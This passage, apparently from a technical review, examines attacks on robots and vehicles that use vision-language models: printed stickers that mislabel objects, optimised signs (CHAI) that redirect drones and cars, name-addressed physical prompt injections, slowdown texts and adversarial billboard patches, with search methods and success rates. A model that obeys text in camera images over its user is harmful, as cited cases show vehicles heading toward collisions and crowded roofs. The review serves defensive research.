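where $v_i$ is the position of crop $i$ in the joint embedding and $t$ is the position of the requested phrase. The more closely the two point in the same direction, the higher the score. If the best-scoring crop exceeds a threshold of 0.28, the system discards DETIC's label for it and marks it as the requested object. It keeps DETIC's outline and depth, so the robot has the wrong name for the thing but still knows exactly where it is.

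Suppose a robot is asked for a cup, and one camera frame contains a bowl, a book and a sticker with "cup" printed on it. In this invented example, the bowl scores 0.22, the book 0.18 and the sticker 0.29. The sticker has the highest score and passes the threshold, so the system labels it "cup". If the robot had approached from the side, where the word was harder to read, the sticker might have scored 0.26, below the threshold, and kept DETIC's label.

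A stricter threshold would not help. In episodes without stickers, Iranmanesh and Liu found that the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. They report that stickers score in the same range as the real object, so a threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also reject the cup. They consider this almost inevitable because the sticker carries the same words as the request, but that doesn't quite follow, since CLIP compares those words with two different pictures. If the sticker scored higher than the real cup, as SCAM's results for the original CLIP model suggest it could, raising the threshold would be even worse.

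The system then writes the label into a map that divides the home into cubes 5 cm wide. A simple program with four stages (go to the object, pick it up, go to the destination, put it down) sends the robot to the cubes labelled "cup" and commands it to pick up whatever is there.

No stage of this sequence rechecks the label, so the error can persist after the sticker leaves view. In several episodes, the robot labelled the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it. As with the cars that remembered road signs, one labelling error is enough, and the error can occur in any frame that shows the sticker.

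The experiment doesn't show how many of the errors depended on the map. Iranmanesh and Liu report that the robot used stored coordinates in every successful attack, but this robot uses them for every pick. They also note that the sticker was in view at the moment of the pick. Running CLIP again at that point might well have led to the same mistake. The map would matter most if somebody removed the sticker after the robot had seen it, which Iranmanesh and Liu did not test.

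### Forty wrong picks in 59 episodes

The HomeRobot validation set has 1,199 episodes, and the robot does poorly in most of them even without an attack. Iranmanesh and Liu therefore kept only the episodes in which, with no sticker present, the robot found the object, picked it up and carried it to the destination.

| First failure without a sticker | Episodes | Wrong picks with a sticker |
|---|---|---|
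| Finding the object | 860 | Not counted |
| Picking it up | 159 | Not counted |
| Reaching the destination | 121 | Not counted |
| Putting it down | 49 | 33 |
| None | 10 | 7 |

The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the remaining 59 episodes, an attack success rate of 67.8%. The rate without the attack is zero because the researchers selected only episodes in which the robot had not picked up the wrong object. It delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40 episodes. In the other 33, it carried the object to the destination but failed to put it down, as it had with the right object when there was no attack.

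The 67.8% figure is exact for these 59 episodes and sticker positions, as Iranmanesh and Liu say, because they used every episode that met their criterion. Estimating the rate in other rooms means treating the episodes as a sample. The 95% confidence interval is then about 55% to 78% for 40 out of 59, and about 40% to 89% for the seven out of ten in the bottom row.

The interval accounts for chance but not for the selection of episodes. The selection could raise the rate because the 59 episodes are the ones in which this robot navigated well, and a robot that never gets near the sticker can't be fooled by it. It could also lower the rate, because in many of the 860 episodes where the robot never found the real object, it might have found a sticker placed closer to the start.

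In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife. DETIC's box around the knife included some of the printed word in the background, CLIP gave the whole crop a high score, and the robot picked up the knife. Three cases out of 59 are too few for a useful rate, but they are the most worrying in the study because they show that a label can make a robot fetch a dangerous object without being attached to it. Iranmanesh and Liu point out that the developers of TidyBot, a tidying robot that uses CLIP, had already seen it classify things in the background of a crop as if they were the object in front.

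Iranmanesh and Liu did not run a control like SCAM's painted-over notes, using either a blank sticker or one that named something else. The scores from episodes without stickers make it unlikely that a blank sticker would have passed the threshold, so the printed word is the best explanation for the 37 stickers the robot grasped. But a control would have shown whether the extra item on the table caused any of the errors by itself.

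The paper also does not make clear whether the runs without stickers included the CLIP stage. It attributes their failures to the "unmodified agent", which suggests that they did not. In that case, the attacked runs added both a sticker and an encoder. The encoder alone probably changed little, because in the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the robot behaved as it had before.

### How much carries over to robots in homes

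The standard HomeRobot software chooses the object using DETIC alone, without CLIP. Iranmanesh and Liu say that printed words do not affect DETIC because it has no joint embedding of pictures and text, but they did not test this. They expected an attack on the standard robot to have no effect, so they added the CLIP stage and attacked that.

They regard the modified robot as representative partly because other robot systems, such as TidyBot and the navigation agent EmbCLIP, use CLIP, and newer models such as OpenVLA use SigLIP, which writing can also mislead. They report misleading EmbCLIP itself with printed text but give no success rate. EmbCLIP can only navigate, and HomeRobot was, according to them, the only open simulation benchmark in which a robot could both take open-ended requests and move objects. Keeping DETIC's boxes and changing only the labels also let them trace each error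 to a single stage.

This is a fair case for studying the design, but it supports some comparisons better than others. TidyBot looks like the closest match, since it also uses CLIP to classify crops of objects. OpenVLA is a much weaker match because it has no threshold to pass and no map in which to store a label. A word that changes how SigLIP encodes a scene might affect the arm's motion in some other way or not at all, and the 67.8% figure does not measure that effect.

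The simulated grasp also differs from a real one, because HomeRobot lets a pick command succeed if the robot is close enough, without calculating any contact between gripper and object. A real gripper would struggle to lift a sticker off a table, so a real attacker would more likely put the label on a bottle or a box, which the robot could carry. CLIP's input would then include the object's shape as well as the word, and the SCAM results suggest that the word would have less influence if it filled less of the crop. The attack could therefore succeed less often with labelled objects than with stickers lying on their own, but each success would have worse consequences.

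Iranmanesh and Liu stress that they did not optimise the stickers and that the robot saw them from uncontrolled angles. But their setup favoured the attack. They put each sticker on an unobstructed surface, at a height the camera could see and facing the robot's approach, and printed on it the name of the object the robot was about to look for. A visitor planting a sticker would have to guess both the robot's route and the object someone would request. A sticker reading "cup" should do nothing when someone asks for a bottle, but it can stay on the shelf for weeks until someone asks for a cup.

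## Signs that give orders to drones and vehicles

The household robot could only attach a wrong name to an object, because nothing in its recognition stage could follow a sentence. A VLM that decides where a drone lands or when a car brakes can read a whole sign and act on it. Burbano and colleagues, at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested this with CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". (Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.)

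Only some of their signs contain commands, despite the name. In the driving tests, the sign carries a command for the car, which is visual prompt injection. In the landing test, the sign contains a false statement about a roof, and in the tracking test it gives a car a false identity, which is a typographic attack.

### How CHAI searches for a sign

Simply holding up a sign often fails. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o was choosing the action for a car and stopped it for pedestrians on a crossing, despite a sign with an instruction to proceed. When the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, GPT-4o chose to proceed.

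CHAI's black-box attacker, who knows the model's task and standing instructions, can rehearse on test pictures. But they don't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so one sign has to work in many. In plain notation, the search looks for

$$\max_{w,\,c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(p,\;g(I_i;\,w,c)) = y_i\,\big]$$

where $w$ is the sign's wording, $c$ its appearance, $I_i$ one of $n$ practice pictures and $g$ the step that pastes the sign into the picture. The VLM $f$ receives the result with its usual prompt $p$, and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The term in brackets counts as 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the best sign is the one that works in the most pictures. Unlike the usual optimisation of an adversarial patch, CHAI needs only the model's answers, so an attacker can run it on a commercial model.

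There are too many possible signs to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first stage, another language model receives a description of the task and vehicle, the target's prompt and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short phrase. The program pastes the phrase into the practice pictures in high-contrast lettering and records how often it works. It then gives the language model the score and requests a different phrase, repeating the process until it has ten.

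The second stage chooses the phrase and colours together, using the cross-entropy method. The program draws phrases and colours at random, tests the resulting signs and keeps the best. It then makes the features of those signs more likely in the next draw. If it keeps five of 20 signs, and four of the five use the same phrase, that phrase will appear on roughly 80% of the next batch. The colours narrow down in the same way. The paper's general formula also covers position, rotation and font, but the experiments optimised only the phrase and colours, to limit the number of queries.

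The researchers compared CHAI with an earlier method, *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024). In SceneTAP, a language model examines a picture and a question about it, chooses a plausible wrong answer and picks a suitable surface in the scene. An image generator then writes the answer there in a natural-looking style. In a preliminary test on 100 picture-question pairs, Cao and colleagues found that text that fitted both the question and the scene misled the model most often. They also printed some of their texts, and photographs of the printed versions still misled GPT-4o.

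SceneTAP is at a disadvantage against CHAI because it gets no feedback from the target about which texts work. But it can tailor each text to a single known picture, while CHAI's signs have to work in many pictures.

### Four tests and their no-attack rates

In the landing test, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and the VLM chooses between an empty roof and one crowded with people. The attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. The pictures come from a simulator.

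The tracking test uses CloudTrack, a system that helps drones follow objects. A detector finds the cars in a simulated street, and a VLM checks which one fits a description, here a Santa Cruz police car. The attacker puts lettering on a civilian car.

DriveLM is a driving system in which a VLM answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action, such as braking. The researchers took real street photographs in which the wrong action could cause a collision and pasted in signs that ordered a different action.

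For the fourth test, the researchers placed a small robotic car behind a second one, so that the right command was to stop. They printed the signs and put them on or beside the second car, then photographed the scene with the first car's camera in varied positions and lighting.

They ran each test with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's target. The search had not used any of the pictures in the first three tests.

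| Test | Model | No attack | With CHAI sign | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 71.4% | 71 |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 30 |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 91.0% | 91 |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 52 |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 80 |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 18 |
| Robotic car, sign on obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 83 |
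| Robotic car, sign on obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 37 |
| Robotic car, sign at the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% | 88 |
| Robotic car, sign at the side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% | 25 |

Without a sign, GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer. The signs misled it at nearly the same rates on the practice pictures as on the unseen ones (72.8% for landing, 92.0% for tracking and 81.8% for driving), so they did not depend on particular views. When the researchers optimised a separate landing sign for each picture, success on those pictures rose to 84.4%, but it fell to 48.4% on unseen ones. SceneTAP, which they ran only on the practice pictures, misled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time in the landing test and 77.0% in the tracking test.

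Some headline figures differ slightly from these. The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* both give a maximum of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but the highest rate in the paper's results tables is 92.5%. The university also gives 68.1% for drone landing, lower than the paper's figure.

The InternVL results are much weaker evidence. On the unseen driving pictures, the model chose the attacker's action half the time with the sign and a third of the time without it. Both figures have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the sign may have had little effect. The rain test also suggests that InternVL's figures are noisy. When the researchers applied a rain filter to the landing and tracking pictures, the attack success rate against InternVL rose by about ten points in both tests, and it is hard to see why rain would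 make a sign more persuasive. The rate against GPT-4o stayed at 72% for landing and fell to 80% for tracking.

Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o being better at reading. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

All of these percentages count text answers. The answer largely determines where the drone goes in the landing test, but its effect on the vehicle's movement is less certain in the driving test, because Zhang and colleagues found that a driving model's stated decision can contradict its planned path.

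### Flights to the wrong roof and a collision foreseen

The researchers also ran the landing task as a closed loop in AirSim, a drone simulator. One roof was clear and the other had debris on it. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign saying it was safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The model's explanation was that the sign clearly indicated a safe roof, while the clear roof looked empty but had no such indication.

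This is the paper's best evidence that a sign can cause a wrong movement as well as a wrong answer. However, the researchers used the same flight path each time and did not report the number of runs. The 92% therefore measures how reliably one sign works on one approach, and may not apply to other roofs.

In the robotic car example, GPT-4o recognised the other vehicle and read the sign on it. Its response noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the car to go forward because the sign suggested that it was safe. That explanation may not give the real cause of the decision, but it rules out the simplest account of the failure, that the sign kept the model from detecting the danger. A better obstacle detector would not have helped unless it could overrule the VLM.

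The success rates count the commands that the model gave in response to photographs. The paper doesn't report how many times the car hit anything, although it describes the result as closed-loop and UC Santa Cruz describes a car driving autonomously through the halls of an engineering building.

### Wording, colour and the missing blank sign

The no-attack photographs of the robotic car showed no sign, rather than a sign with neutral words as a control. This is probably a minor problem for GPT-4o, since the sign at the side covered nothing important and worked even better. For InternVL, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the words.

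The paper's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, partly fills this gap. One version of the attack used poorly chosen wording with optimised colours, and another used the phrases found by the search in plain colours such as black and white.

| Test | Model | Poor wording, optimised colours | Searched wording, plain colours | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
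| Drone landing | InternVL | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| DriveLM (orders to proceed only) | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| DriveLM (orders to proceed only) | InternVL | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

Poorly worded signs had little effect on GPT-4o in the landing and tracking tests, so the mere presence of lettering does not explain its errors. But poorly worded lettering on a car raised InternVL's error rate in the tracking test from 14.5% to 40.5%.

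Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than colour, and the results in all six rows support this. However, the design exaggerates the effect of wording. For landing and tracking, they took the poor wording from cases in which SceneTAP had failed to find a good phrase. Overall, SceneTAP succeeded 77% of the time against GPT-4o in the tracking test, so the 0% in the table is not typical of its phrases. In the driving test, the "poor" wording was a random phrase from CHAI's list, and the gap was only about eight points for both models.

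The benefit of colour is also hard to isolate. The plain-colour version used every phrase on the list, while the full search could select the best one, so part of the jump from 25.5% to 72.8% in the landing test may come from a better phrase. The ignored sign that worked in new colours shows that colour can matter, but according to UC Santa Cruz the researchers don't yet know why.

The CHAI paper also tried an adversarial patch in the landing test, with full access to the model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The paper presents this as a sign that readable text is the more practical attack. That may well be true, but the rates for CHAI come from different models, GPT-4o and InternVL.

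### Signs for a machine whose task is unknown

A real attacker may not be able to test the attack on the target beforehand or find out what its user has asked for. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows little more than the system's name. In a preliminary test, they told four chatbots that their name was Nova and showed them pictures containing an order to drop their task. All four obeyed when the order was addressed to Nova, two obeyed when it named nobody, and none obeyed when it was addressed to Bob.

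The team therefore wrote signs that address the model by name. A language model produced 100 candidate orders, and the team pasted each onto an everyday object, such as a paper bag, at random places in a scene. They kept the order that a separate, openly available model could read most accurately. They chose where to put the object by using CLIP to find the parts of the scene likely to draw the most attention from a model. None of these steps required access to the target.

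They then tested the signs on a small camera-equipped ground vehicle that a VLM navigated through offices and along an outdoor road. Across six models of GPT-4o's generation, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time. In simulations with ten models, most success rates were above 70%, but the attack worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku in only 16% to 35% of trials. The researchers suggest this was because the model was worse at reading the text.

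Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target word appeared in the model's reply, but they give no rate for runs without a sign. A word such as "stop" could appear even without a sign, since it is among the vehicle's six normal commands.

Their tests of distance and angle help to fill this gap. The models obeyed the sign in 81% to 99% of trials at one metre, but in only 5% to 36% at five metres and 3% to 31% when the camera viewed it from 60 degrees to one side. A model is unlikely to take the same action more often without a sign than with a barely readable one, so its rate without a sign should be no more than 3% to 28%, depending on the model. The sign must therefore cause most of the effect at close range.

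The short range limits how useful such a sign would be on a road. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second, so an attacker would need much larger lettering than fits on a paper bag. A model on a slow delivery robot would have far more time to read the sign.

### When the sign contradicts the user

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, object that CHAI's prompts were open questions, such as which action the car should take. No user had given a conflicting instruction, so a model that followed the sign was not disobeying anyone. This is a fair objection to the driving test in particular, where GPT-4o sometimes explained its choice as following a traffic signal.

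The team instead tested text that directly conflicts with the user's instruction. In one example, the user asks a robot to put a credit card on a shelf, but the picture contains an order to throw the card in the bin. The team added the text in plain white letters in a corner of the picture, without optimising it. Most of the seven models could read the text in more than 80% of pictures, but they seldom changed their plans because of it.

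With no defence in place, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 5.5%, GPT-4o 8.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.5%. These rates are far below CHAI's. GPT-5 was apparently ignoring nearly all text in the pictures, since it also followed only 3.7% of helpful texts, such as warnings, whereas GPT-4o followed 65.0%. A vehicle that did the same would be unsafe, because it would ignore a sign warning of a collapsed bridge.

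Plain text in a corner is also a weak attack. When Chang and colleagues added stock phrases from text-based prompt injection, the average success rate of misleading texts against GPT-4o in an image-editing task rose from 7.8% to 28.7%. Adding more attention-grabbing elements lowered it to 4.7%, perhaps because they obscured the actual order.

Newer models do not all behave like GPT-5. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, with text aimed at assistants in wearable cameras. Larger models were generally easier to mislead, and the Gemini models and the largest Qwen3-VL model were among the most vulnerable. Both models in the CHAI tests date from 2024, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the weakness persists in at least some model families.

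### Text that delays a decision

A sign can be dangerous even if it only delays the model's decision. Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, so the more they write, the longer they take. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) searched for text that makes a model reason for as long as possible about a simple driving decision.

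They first tested 1,500 candidate texts and found that certain words early in the model's reply predicted a long reply. A search program then combined parts of the most effective texts and scored each combination on the first 32 tokens of the reply, so it rarely needed the full reply. These scores ranked the texts in roughly the same order as the actual delays, with a correlation of 0.73.

The researchers ran the search on Gemma 3, then tried the four best texts on 3,000 new road pictures with Gemma 3 and two other models. Every text slowed every model. The delays ranged from 1.15 to 3.11 times the normal response time for the other two models and reached 6.96 times for Gemma 3.

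Unlike CHAI, this study tested unrelated text as a control. On a subset of 100 pictures, unrelated text left response times at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal, while one of the optimised texts made them 3.5 to 16.8 times longer. The delay therefore came from the content of the text, not the presence of a sign.

Han and colleagues also printed a text on A3 paper and placed it about two metres from a robot's camera. The text slowed the three models by factors of 2.03 to 4.74. The test had three repetitions in one office, with the camera and sign stationary, so it shows that a printed version can work but not how well it would work if either were moving.

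In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to decide with unrelated text in view and 47.7 seconds with the optimised text. Even eight seconds is far too long for emergency braking, so any sensible design would use a faster system for that. The delay matters more for decisions that have to wait for the VLM, such as how to get around a blocked road, because the car might be stopped in a live traffic lane in the meantime.

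### Whether bystanders would notice

People can read all of these signs, so someone might object to them. An attacker could reduce this risk by using a foreign language. Burbano and colleagues show single examples in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English misled GPT-4o. Ling and colleagues tested this more systematically and found that the effect of changing the language depended heavily on the model. Switching from English to Chinese reduced the success rate only from 95% to 88% against GPT-4o, but from 98% to 19% against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker could also show the message on a screen and delete it afterwards.

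A sign that people and machines read differently would be a better disguise. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) studies a font that comes close to this. It places a letter with sharp outlines on top of a softly shaded one, so a line of text contains two phrases. The team made 300 such pictures and asked ten people to write down everything they could read. When the pictures were shown at full size, people read both phrases correctly in 96.0% of them.

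Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, transcribed the sharp phrase correctly in 80% to 100% of the pictures and the shaded phrase in at most 1%, even when the prompt explained that there were two phrases. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and both people and models could read only the shaded phrase.

This font hides text from the models, but an attacker needs the models to read it. If the order is in sharp outlines, people can read it too, although the second phrase may distract them. A system that shrinks its camera image drastically might be an exception, because it might read only the shaded phrase, while a person next to the sign sees the sharp one first. İncidelen and colleagues tested only transcription, so it's unknown whether a model would obey either phrase.

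The volunteers who rated the signs in the study by Ling and colleagues also read at least as well as the models. They found text tilted by 45 degrees perfectly clear, although the tilt reduced how often GPT-4o obeyed the signs in one simulated city from 92% to 43%. But people who can read a sign may still not be suspicious of it. A strange sentence on a paper bag may look like a joke or an advertisement, particularly to someone who doesn't know that a passing robot can read.

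### Clear orders and garbled text in driving models

CHAI used general-purpose models in its driving test and left models trained specifically for driving to future work. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two such driving models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which are VLAs that write brief reasoning and plan a path. It changed only the text instructions that the models receive alongside the camera images.

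Clearly worded malicious instructions had almost no effect. The average error of the planned path was 0.84 to 0.88 metres with various malicious instructions, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres with neutral text. The models' written reasoning also changed very little.

Garbled text was far more disruptive, even when its original meaning was harmless. The researchers scrambled words, changed capitalization and added typos. In closed-loop simulations of 50 driving scenes, the garbled text pushed Alpamayo 1 off its normal path in 72% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%.

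Those rates probably include some chance variation. The simulator's results vary somewhat between runs, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if, at any point, the car strayed further than in a clean run for long enough. A second clean run might sometimes meet that condition too. Collision counts are easier to interpret. For Alpamayo 1, the count rose by three or four among the scenes in which an attack had succeeded.

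The two results would be consistent if the models had learned to rely little on the meaning of their instructions. Driving models often receive nearly the same text every time, so a malicious sentence may have little effect, while a string of misspelt words is unlike anything in their training data. The models would then be failing because the text is unfamiliar, not because they obey it.

A driving model that ignores its text prompt might still follow a malicious sign, because the sign's text reaches it through the camera image. A model can learn to disregard its prompt if the prompt never affects how it should drive, but it still has to follow some of the signs it passes.

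## Roadside advertising patches against driving models

The signs in the CHAI tests had to be readable, so a passer-by could understand them and object. An adversarial patch on an advertising panel has no message, and most people would probably take it for a poster. Two studies from Clemson University in the United States tested whether such patches can make driving models recommend dangerous actions. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compared three models under attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) used the same models and scenes to test whether a patch made for one model works on another.

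Both studies report that the patches usually worked. However, several of their figures contradict each other, and neither tested a panel of random noise as a control.

### Three ways of joining vision to language

The three models are Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. All are openly available, rely on cameras alone and give their driving advice in text.

Dolphins uses cross-attention, extra connections through which the language model draws on the encoded image while it writes. The tested version of OmniDrive uses the simpler template described at the start, in which a small network connects the image encoder to the language model. LeapVAD has two modules. The first, a VLM called Qwen-VL-7B, identifies critical objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights. The second decides what to do, using a small language model for quick decisions and GPT-4 for harder ones.

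### A search by random trial patches

Both studies assume a black-box attacker, so the search needs a way to score a model's answers. Fernandez and colleagues wrote a target sentence for each scene, such as advice to accelerate because the road is clear, and used CLIP's text encoder to compare it with the model's answer:

$$L = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{answer}},\, e_{\text{target}})$$

Here $e_{\text{answer}}$ and $e_{\text{target}}$ are the embeddings of the answer and target sentences in CLIP's joint space, and cos is the cosine similarity that the household robot used to match objects with requests. A lower loss $L$ means the answer is closer to the target. Comparing embeddings lets the same search work on models that phrase their answers differently.

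The search method, natural evolution strategies, starts from a patch of random noise. In each round, the program generates 20 random patterns of small colour changes. It adds each pattern to the current patch and also subtracts it, which gives 40 trial patches. Suppose that adding one pattern produces a loss of 0.38 and subtracting it produces 0.42. Adding is slightly better, so the program moves the patch a little way in that direction. It does this for all 20 patterns at once:

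$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[L(\theta_t+\sigma\epsilon_i)-L(\theta_t-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_t$ is the patch after $t$ rounds, $\epsilon_i$ is one of the $N = 20$ random patterns, $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial changes and $\alpha$ the length of the step.

The program tries 6,000 patches over 150 rounds. Fernandez and colleagues give the total as about 6,000 queries, but they also describe scoring each patch on five randomly varied versions of the picture, which would take 30,000. The variations were slight: shifts of up to five pixels, brightness changes of up to 10% and small changes in contrast. They did not include the changes in angle and size that occur as a car drives past.

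It is also unclear which model the first study attacked during the search. One passage describes scoring each trial patch by querying Dolphins, but another refers to querying the VLMs in the plural. If the search used only Dolphins, the results for the other two models already measure transfer.

### Results at the crosswalk and on the highway

Both scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch fills a one-metre-square advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the second, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a two-metre-wide patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right into the barrier.

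Fernandez and colleagues measured the share of camera frames in which the model gave the dangerous advice. The advice figures below combine both scenes, while the pedestrian figures come only from the crosswalk scene.

| Model | Dangerous advice, no patch | Dangerous advice, patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
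| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The study calls the last two columns detection rates, but they measure how often the model's description contained words such as "pedestrian", "person" or "crossing", so a statement that no person was ahead would count as a detection. The patch search also rewarded answers that described the road as clear, so a model could have left the pedestrian out of its answer even if its encoder still registered one.

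LeapVAD's results suggest that some of the failures came after perception. At the crosswalk, its output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and included the dangerous advice in 68.4%. These add up to 116.6%, so if both figures cover the same frames, at least 16.6% of the outputs must have included both. By the same calculation, in at least a third of the highway frames, the output mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards it. In the CHAI test, GPT-4o's output similarly noted a possible collision but instructed the robotic car to go forward.

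Both studies measure advice on sampled frames and do not report collisions, although they describe their tests as closed-loop. Dangerous advice may not produce an equally dangerous path. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues garbled the text given to the Alpamayo driving models, changes in the written reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path.

### Distances and frame counts that don't add up

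The patches worked best when the car was 10 to 25 metres away, which is roughly when it has to commit to braking or steering. Beyond 30 metres the patch was too small, and within five metres it was too distorted. Fernandez and colleagues describe OmniDrive as consistently the most vulnerable model in the 10-to-25-metre range, with success rates of 82% to 91% at the crosswalk and 85% to 90% on the highway. LeapVAD's rates were 8 to 16 percentage points lower than the other models'.

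Yet the attack's overall success rate is lowest against OmniDrive. Both statements could be true if OmniDrive resisted the attack much better than the other models outside the critical range, but this is hard to believe for the highway. The overall rate there was 81.7% for LeapVAD and 75.6% for OmniDrive, even though LeapVAD reportedly did better in the critical range and closer in. LeapVAD's extra failures would have to come from farther away, where the attack supposedly didn't work.

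The reported highway success rates of 75.6% to 81.7% are also too high for an attack that fails beyond 30 metres. The billboard becomes visible at 80 metres, so more than half of the approach lies beyond 30 metres, and such an attack's success rate over the whole approach could not be much above 40%.

The reported number of frames is also too high for the stated speeds and distances. Fernandez and colleagues took one frame every half-second from the moment the patch became visible and report 8 to 12 frames per run. But a car covers the last 30 metres in 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h, enough for seven or eight frames, and 80 metres in 3.4 seconds at 85 km/h, enough for about seven. LeapVAD's longest series of consecutive errors on the highway averaged 7.8 frames, more than the whole approach should have produced. Perhaps the cars drove more slowly than stated or the researchers sampled more often.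 Either would change how long the errors lasted in seconds.

The second study, which used the same scenes and search settings, further weakens the comparison between models. OmniDrive's crosswalk rate was 71.8% in the first study and 84.4% in the second. On the highway, LeapVAD was the easiest model to attack in the first study and the hardest in the second. Repeating an experiment can shift a result by 8 to 13 points, so an overall difference of 2.5 points between models means very little.

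The first study's architectural explanations are unconvincing because they conflict. In one passage it attributes the attack's limited effect to OmniDrive's small connecting network, and in another it attributes the model's uniform vulnerability to the same network.

### The missing random-noise patch

The models normally gave safe advice without a patch, but this does not show that the optimised pattern caused the errors. A bright panel of random noise might have caused errors too. Liang and colleagues used a plain grey square to rule out this kind of effect in their own tests. A random-noise control would have been easy to run here, because every search starts from random noise.

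The patch may be too small in the images Dolphins processes for the search to work. Those images are 336 by 336 pixels, and Fernandez and colleagues report that the bus-shelter patch takes up 5% to 7% of the image width when the car is 10 metres from the crosswalk. The patch, originally 512 pixels wide, would therefore be only 17 to 24 pixels wide in the model's input. If shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, each pixel that reaches the model blends several hundred from the patch, and random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. The 40 trial patches in each round would then be nearly identical in the model's input, so comparing them would probably do little to guide the search.

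Mentions of a pedestrian fell from 92% to 21%. Either plain noise on such a small panel or this search could have caused the drop. Both explanations would be surprising, and the published details are not enough to tell which is right.

### Does a patch work on a model it wasn't made for?

An attacker who rents a billboard won't know which models the passing cars use. Fernandez and colleagues therefore optimised a patch for each model and tested it on all three. These are the success rates at the crosswalk:

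| Patch optimised on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

They define the transfer rate from model $i$ to model $j$ as

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{ij}}{\text{ASR}_{ii}}$$

where $\text{ASR}_{ij}$ is the success rate of model $i$'s patch on model $j$. The Dolphins patch succeeded in 76.0% of frames on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive. Its transfer rate to OmniDrive is therefore 58.3 / 76.0, or 0.77, meaning that the patch kept 77% of its effectiveness.

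The study reports transfer rates of 73% to 91% and concludes that a mixture of different models offers little protection. A single patch optimised on all three models succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of cases. Combining the three models' predictions lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but it still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases.

Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that shared image encoders are the main reason for transfer. They group Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based models, and argue that OmniDrive is partly isolated because it uses a different encoder, EVA-CLIP. This conclusion depends on a calculation error. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD itself, a transfer rate of 1.01. The study reports 0.85, apparently because the researchers divided by OmniDrive's own rate of 84.4%. The same error appears in the highway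 results.

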